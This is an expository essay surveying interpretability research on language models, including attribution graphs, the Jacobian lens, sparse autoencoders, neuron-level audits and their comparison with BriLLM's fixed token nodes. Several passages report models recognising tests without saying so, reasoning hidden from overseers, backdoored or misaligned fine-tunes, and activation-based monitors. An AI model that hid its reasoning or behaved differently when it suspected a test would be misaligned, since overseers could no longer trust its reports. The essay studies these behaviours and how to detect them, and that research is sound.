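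Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used these graphs to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as a single fact about Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Texas features combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

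The experiment is strong evidence about one prompt. It tested the role of the Texas features as well as their label, and the answer changed in such a specific way that a chance disruption is unlikely to explain it. Producing the graph still took human judgement, because the researchers grouped related features by hand and named each group.

They also estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture just part of what the model does. Zhao and colleagues haven't published a comparable figure for BriLLM.

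### Reading a vector as a list of words

A sparse autoencoder's features need descriptions, but researchers can avoid writing them by using the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies $W_U$, the matrix that produces a transformer's output scores, to a vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Researchers then read the highest-ranked words. This works fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the model may store the same information along different directions.

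The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, then averaged over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$:

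$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because a vector may have an unusual effect in one particular text, and the J-lens is supposed to pick out words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

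Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one vocabulary item. These directions are the closest thing in an ordinary transformer to BriLLM's nodes, since there is exactly one per token and we know which token each belongs to. But BriLLM assigns words to its nodes before training, whereas the J-lens assigns words to directions afterwards, based on how the trained model uses its vectors.

The lens can therefore find words that aren't in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the vector lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The answer changed to "6".

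They repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to compute "8", rather than that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer and the swap changed it directly.

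A word can also appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks involving passages in languages such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all of them. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An observer relying on the lens would have identified the language correctly in every task but misjudged the word's role in continuing the passage.

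A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. In a text with lines of even width, the model has to track their length to know where to break the next one. The model did this well although no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer.

The J-lens picks up only a small part of each vector. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt vectors from at most about 25 word directions at a time, which typically accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In questions with an unstated middle step, however, this part affected the answer more than the rest did. They split the model's representation of the middle step into the part that word directions could describe and the much larger remainder. Swapping the first part gave the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.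 When they also prevented the second swap from affecting the word directions, its success rate fell to 6%.

This is better evidence for word-sized units than anything in the BriLLM paper. It suggests that a trained model does some of its reasoning through representations that correspond to single words, at least on questions with a clear intermediate step.

Words are still a limited set of labels. Barez and colleagues point out that a concept such as "photoperiodism" may span several tokens, so it has no direction of its own in the basic lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem. The lens also ranks words for any vector, even if none suits it, and in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5 the rankings were mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix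 for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor results. This version found unstated intermediate steps more reliably.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several of their field's methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of voxels tested, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

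Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia models, a family of open transformers, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on versions with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated that feature.

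In the January 2026 revision, trained and random networks still score similarly in many settings, especially for the larger models. The random networks were never trained, so they can't have learned the concepts. The researchers also tested a control version in which they gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, so nothing in the network consistently identified the token. This version scored near chance.

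The control suggests why the random networks score so well. A network with random weights still produces similar activations each time "bank" appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active for "bank", and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues used entropy, as Diederich did for attention, to check how many different tokens strongly activated each feature. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features were less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as expected if the model was building more abstract concepts.

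The experiment shows that a good average label score is weak evidence that a model has learned anything, because a code for individual tokens gets the same score. BriLLM's nodes are such a code, and their labels would be just as accurate if every weight were random. The experiment does not show that learned features are meaningless. The California swap is stronger evidence of learning, since a random network has no facts about state capitals for the swap to redirect.

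### Errors, dictionary sizes and baselines

A dictionary also leaves out some of the information in a model's activations. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the rise in the model's loss with the rise from removing the activations completely. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the reconstruction from a dictionary of about 4,000 features raised the loss 21% as much as removing the activations did. The gap is larger in absolute terms for larger models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4, running on activations reconstructed with a dictionary of 16 million features, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

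Researchers can shrink the error by using a larger dictionary or allowing more active features, but this makes the explanation longer. Attribution graphs at least show the missing part as separate error nodes. These nodes have no description, so a path traced back to one stops there. The error may also contain the rare behaviour a safety researcher is looking for, which the average loss would hardly reveal.

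The features found depend on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic presents this as a useful "knob", because a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand and a large one shows finer distinctions. That is reasonable for describing a model at different levels of detail, but it's a problem for anyone who wants the model's own basic units, since there is no obvious size at which to stop. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first one, and a feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". BriLLM's designers face a similar choice when they decide whether "bank" gets one node or several, but they make it before training rather than after.

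Simple methods often do as well as sparse autoencoder features. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect one property, such as whether a user intends harm. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary baselines on 113 datasets. The features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent advantage. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind got a similarly disappointing result when it tried to detect harmful requests that differed from the training examples.

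The best defense of learned features is that researchers can only train a probe for a concept they already know to look for. They can collect examples of harmful requests and train a probe to detect them, but they wouldn't train one for "Texas" unless they suspected the model was using it as an intermediate step. Learned features therefore make more sense as a source of hypotheses than as detectors for known concepts. Researchers still need to test each hypothesis, as the Dallas researchers did.

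### From explaining models to translating their activations

These difficulties have changed the main research teams' goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the Google DeepMind team in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which the team can measure its progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal and argues that good measures of interpretability and steady improvement on them could produce an interpretable GPT-1. That would be a striking result, but Zhao and colleagues suggest they already have more, since they claim both full interpretability and GPT-1's core ability.

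Anthropic made a similar move a year after Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers who read only a model's text will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

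Researchers have had more success translating activations into text than explaining every mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Ordinary sentences take the place of the list of features that a sparse autoencoder uses.

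The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could develop a private code, or the first could add false details that happen to help the second. But the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that the team tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used the descriptions to find cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and checked these findings with other methods.

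According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on translation tools, though the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They also explain less than a circuit does, but a sentence such as "the model suspects a test" could help an overseer decide whether to investigate, even if nobody knows which weights produced the suspicion or what it will lead to.

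### Fixed nodes and learned features compared

The Dallas question is the clearest example of what BriLLM's labels can't cover. Suppose BriLLM's vocabulary included every word in the question, plus "Texas" and "Austin", and the model could answer correctly. The signal would pass through the nodes for the words in the question, such as "capital", "state" and "Dallas". "Texas" isn't one of those words, so its node would play no part. If the model did work out the state first, that step would be somewhere in the signal's 32 numbers.

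BriLLM doesn't use its score for "Texas" after "Dallas" to process the rest of the question. An observer who ranks the model's candidates for the next word might find "Texas" near the top, since the two words often appear together, but the next signal goes from "Dallas" to "is" whatever score "Texas" got. The observer could change that score to zero without affecting the answer, whereas changing the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the answer to one for another state.

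| | BriLLM's nodes | J-lens directions | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | the designer, before training | a calculation on the trained model | a description of examples or effects |
| What can have a label | tokens in the vocabulary | tokens in the vocabulary | whatever the dictionary separates |
| An unstated "Texas" | no active node | can rank high | can be active |
| What the labels leave out | the contents of the signal | about 90% or more of the variation | the reconstruction error |

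BriLLM's labels are more certain than those given to learned features. The node for "bank" is fixed to that token, whereas a feature labelled "Texas" may turn out to respond to cowboys, or to the southern United States in general. Learned features cover more of what an observer wants to know, but the observer has to test their labels and remember that the dictionary only approximates the model. A label for the step that mattered, even an uncertain one, helps explain a prediction more than a certain label for a word already visible in the prompt.

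Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a sparse autoencoder on BriLLM's signals to look for meanings that its nodes don't show. But each pair of tokens has its own matrix, so the signal at "bank" may use a different code from the signal at "river". In the worst case, every node would need its own dictionary. With 100 million tokens of text and a vocabulary of 4,000, each dictionary would have an average of 25,000 signals to train on, and far fewer for rare words. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens for each of their main autoencoders, though their vectors were also much longer.

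The node labels would help with this work because they let a researcher sort the signals by token before looking for features. The signals at "bank" could form one group, and the dictionary would only have to separate the ways they differ. If it found one feature for riverbanks and another for financial institutions, the researcher could swap them and see whether the model's predictions switched between "water" and "loan". The same analysis on a BriLLM with random weights would show how many such features appear by chance.

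## Measurements of individual neurons in trained language models

Training dictionaries would be unnecessary if single neurons were interpretable, but early measurements found few that were. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, OpenAI used language models to explain another model's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that such results had misled the field, and put the share of interpretable neurons in a modern model at roughly 90%.

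These scores come from different models and tests, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress. Better models, better tools, and a change in what counts as interpretable each account for part of it.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The dispute goes back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This became the most famous example of a polysemantic neuron, and superposition became the leading explanation. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If that's right, the neuron always detected a single feature, and researchers mislabeled it by looking for objects instead of a shape.

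Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination for later neurons to use. They had not checked whether any later neuron used that combination, and none does. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

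The retraining experiments are stronger evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have made the original layer hard to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Where the small versions have a single neuron for many kinds of car, the large ones have several neurons for specific cars.

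Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

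A plausible story about how a neuron developed is weak evidence that the neuron is interpretable, because an imaginative person can find a link between almost any two topics. Observing the neuron during training, as Cammarata did, makes the story more credible. A description of the neuron that predicts its behavior on text not used to write the description is stronger evidence still.

### What the 90% figure counts

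The estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, and it counts poles rather than neurons. In many recent transformers, a feed-forward neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after putting the first through a function called SiLU:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad \text{output} = a\,w$$

SiLU behaves much like GeLU, so $g$ works as a gate. When $g$ is strongly negative, the neuron's activation $a$ is close to zero. When $g$ is positive, $u$ determines the sign of $a$. The neuron then adds $a$ times its fixed output vector $w$ to the token's vector. If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, $a$ is about 5.7. If $u$ is −2 instead, $a$ is about −5.7 and the neuron pushes the token's vector in the opposite direction. The two signs are the neuron's poles, and different inputs can produce each one.

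| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

A neuron with a clear job at each pole counts as two successes in this table, even if the two jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles have one main job and the poles are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles. Even for these neurons, an observer has to check the sign before using the label.

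The count also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the auditor includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who looks only at its strongest activations would count one subject instead of several related ones. Similar idioms in two languages could count as one subject or two. The auditor's tool can also affect the count. One of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated functions was often to detect that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text.

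Cammarata puts little weight on the number and says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without one. He cares more about why things share a neuron. That is reasonable for a research essay labelled as a working hypothesis, but the best-known figure in the debate is therefore one of the most weakly supported.

### Weak activations, descriptions and simulations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports firmer numbers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's feed-forward blocks consist of many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

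The first experiment tested how many active neurons matter. For every token, the researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the intact model's loss were 2, its perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8, making the model slightly less certain about each token. The selection is different for each token, and a neuron that is weak on one may be the strongest on the next, so the experiment doesn't show that 92.2% of the neurons are useless.

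They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron when it is strongly active, and which later ones use its output. They grouped occasions with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly for Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes come closer to describing a neuron's role than a list of the texts that activate it does, because two uses that look unrelated may work through the same connections.

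AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the first test, another model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. If half of the passages are random, guessing would score 50%, so the descriptions clearly contain information. But random text is an easy comparison. Hardly any random passages mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American places" would do well. It would be harder to tell passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't, such as a passage about Utah. (A BriLLM node would score 100% on this test even without training.)

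In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. The researchers switched off the real neuron, used the simulated activity instead, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They compared the result with a ceiling, the most damage that could be restored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{damage repaired by the simulation}}{\text{most damage that could be repaired}}$$

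The simulations scored 73% in the range where the neurons are strongly active. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be reversed, a score of 73% means that the simulation reversed about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase. This test is much harder than the first, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron is active as well as when, and because errors count in proportion to their effect on the model's predictions.

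In the third test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. Such texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to achieve with a description that merely happened to fit the examples.

The neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and the descriptions are also most accurate there. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations have a few describable functions, which is a weaker but better supported claim than that each neuron has a single meaning.

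### A neuron that adds "John"

A neuron can look polysemantic because it responds to unrelated inputs, yet still do one thing to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the token's vector.

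An existing automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an observer who relied on it would have missed the connection. The neuron also shows why poles matter, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If superposition were common among neurons, many output vectors would combine unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron that added "John" might also have to add something about volcanoes.

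The measure is lenient in counting "John" as a single concept, since the apostle and the program share only a name. Like BriLLM's node for "bank", the neuron is local with respect to the word rather than its meaning, so an observer who sees it become active still doesn't know which John it refers to. Its one advantage over a BriLLM node is that it can be active before "John" appears in the text, which is when an observer would most want to know about it.

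Shone and Dunlap also moved a neuron's output to other layers to test whether it kept its meaning. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This makes it more practical to follow a computation through the network, since the observer doesn't have to reinterpret the outputs at every layer.

Facts were harder to locate. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the question about the Gospel, these might be neurons for the Bible, for authors and for the name John. Page's localists and their critics both tended to assume that information spread over many units couldn't be read one unit at a time, but here the facts seem to be spread over many neurons that can be interpreted individually.

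### Neurons as safety tools

If neurons are readable, researchers should be able to pick useful ones without training anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons from their descriptions, from the passages that activate them most, and from their J-lens words. They then compared these neurons with tools made for the purpose:

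| Use | Result for the chosen neurons |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering the model's behaviour | about as good as trained methods |

The second result is more impressive. Researchers normally find a steering direction through training, but a neuron's output vector is a direction the model already has. Shone and Dunlap think of each neuron as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts. Pushing the output in the expected direction also counts as an intervention test, at least for the neurons they selected. They chose neurons that looked suitable, so we can't infer from this result how a randomly chosen neuron would do.

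The two also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

Another case study examined unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. Testing the model's answers might not reveal this, because a model that has lost a fact and a model that is blocked from using it can give the same wrong answer.

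### Where superposition might still occur

These results don't rule out superposition altogether. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably occurs in the vectors passed from layer to layer but not in the feed-forward neurons. Every layer writes to the same vector. In GPT-2 Small, that vector has 768 numbers for each token, while the model has 36,864 neurons, or 48 for each number, so the need for compression is much greater in the vector than in the neurons. Linsefors argues that if features also overlapped among the neurons, the interference would add too much noise, and correcting it probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

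Another of Linsefors's reasons comes from a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts. In the feed-forward blocks, it yielded fewer active parts than neurons, whereas superposition would lead one to expect more.

This fits the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which applied ReLU only to the reconstruction and not to its two neurons. In that respect, those neurons are more like the numbers in a transformer's vector than its feed-forward neurons. Five features in two neurons could therefore be a good model of the vector but a poor model of the feed-forward neurons.

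If Linsefors is right, BriLLM's signal poses a problem, because it carries all the context in a list of 32 numbers, where compression would help the model most.

### A smaller share of a larger number

The result about weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

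Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that an observer would have to consider for each token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
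| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If every one of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect description, and a person needed one minute to read each and see how it bore on the prediction, a single token would take more than two years of full-time work. (The number of neurons needed does grow more slowly than the model. The largest Gemma 3 has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.)

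inneratom-ai also question how typical Goodfire's figure is. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and brings the share needed down to 12%. That is still sparse, but less so than the headline suggests.

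The group's other doubt is that the router may make a neuron look more selective than it is, because the neuron processes only the tokens sent to its expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not apply there.

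The evidence in the post does not fully support its title. The study measures how many neurons matter, not whether their descriptions are accurate, and a model could use 286,000 neurons on one token with every one of them perfectly readable. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### Objections to the larger claim

Other researchers had objected to Cammarata's essay before the two November studies came out. *Media Monitor* relays their views from MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%,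 and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

The first objection is now somewhat weaker, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, tested parts of the hunch with measurements, some of which involve interventions. These measurements mostly don't answer Hilton's objection, since a description of each part can be accurate while the way hundreds of thousands of parts work together remains unknown. Cammarata similarly concedes that the news is not a full solution and that it's unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

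*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. This counts against any general rule that a network's own neurons are its natural units. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, before the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so the result is only weak evidence about Qwen.

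testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, sets the Goodfire results against one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Descriptions based on ordinary text may not help much with that. If 1 in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations belongs to a rare mode, a sample of 20 will miss it 98% of the time, and a rare mode could be the one that matters in an unusual situation. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures.

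### Readable units that nobody assigned

The number of neurons someone has to follow depends on what they want to explain. As inneratom-ai acknowledge, the research group Transluce had already shown in November 2025 that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as identifying a city's state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

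A circuit of 100 neurons is compatible with a requirement of 286,000 neurons per token because the circuit explains much less. It can show why a model wrote "are" instead of "is" while leaving the rest of the prediction unexplained. Keeping every aspect of every prediction nearly intact takes the larger number. Lindsey writes that investigations of particular incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A hundred readable neurons might well be enough to show that. Ruling out any hidden problem in the whole model needs something closer to the larger set.

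Readable units have appeared in networks whose designers assigned none, which complicates the case for giving every token a node. That case rested partly on the claim that ordinary networks are unreadable between input and output. If most of their neurons have a few describable functions, ordinary training may already provide most of the benefit for which BriLLM's designers accept the restrictions of fixed nodes, and it produces models that write far better. Fixed nodes still make it certain which token a node belongs to.

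Shone and Dunlap's approach would be worth trying on BriLLM's own neurons. A transformer's neuron has one output vector, so a researcher can read its effect once and use that reading wherever the neuron is active. A BriLLM neuron has no single output vector, because its effect depends on which edge comes next. For each of the 32 neurons at "bank", a researcher could raise its activity slightly and record which of the 4,000 candidate words gained the most. Doing this for every node would produce 128,000 lists of words. If the lists for one neuron at "bank" favoured "loan" and "account" while those for another favoured "water" and "mud", a researcher could read from the neurons a distinction between meanings of "bank" that the node's label doesn't show.
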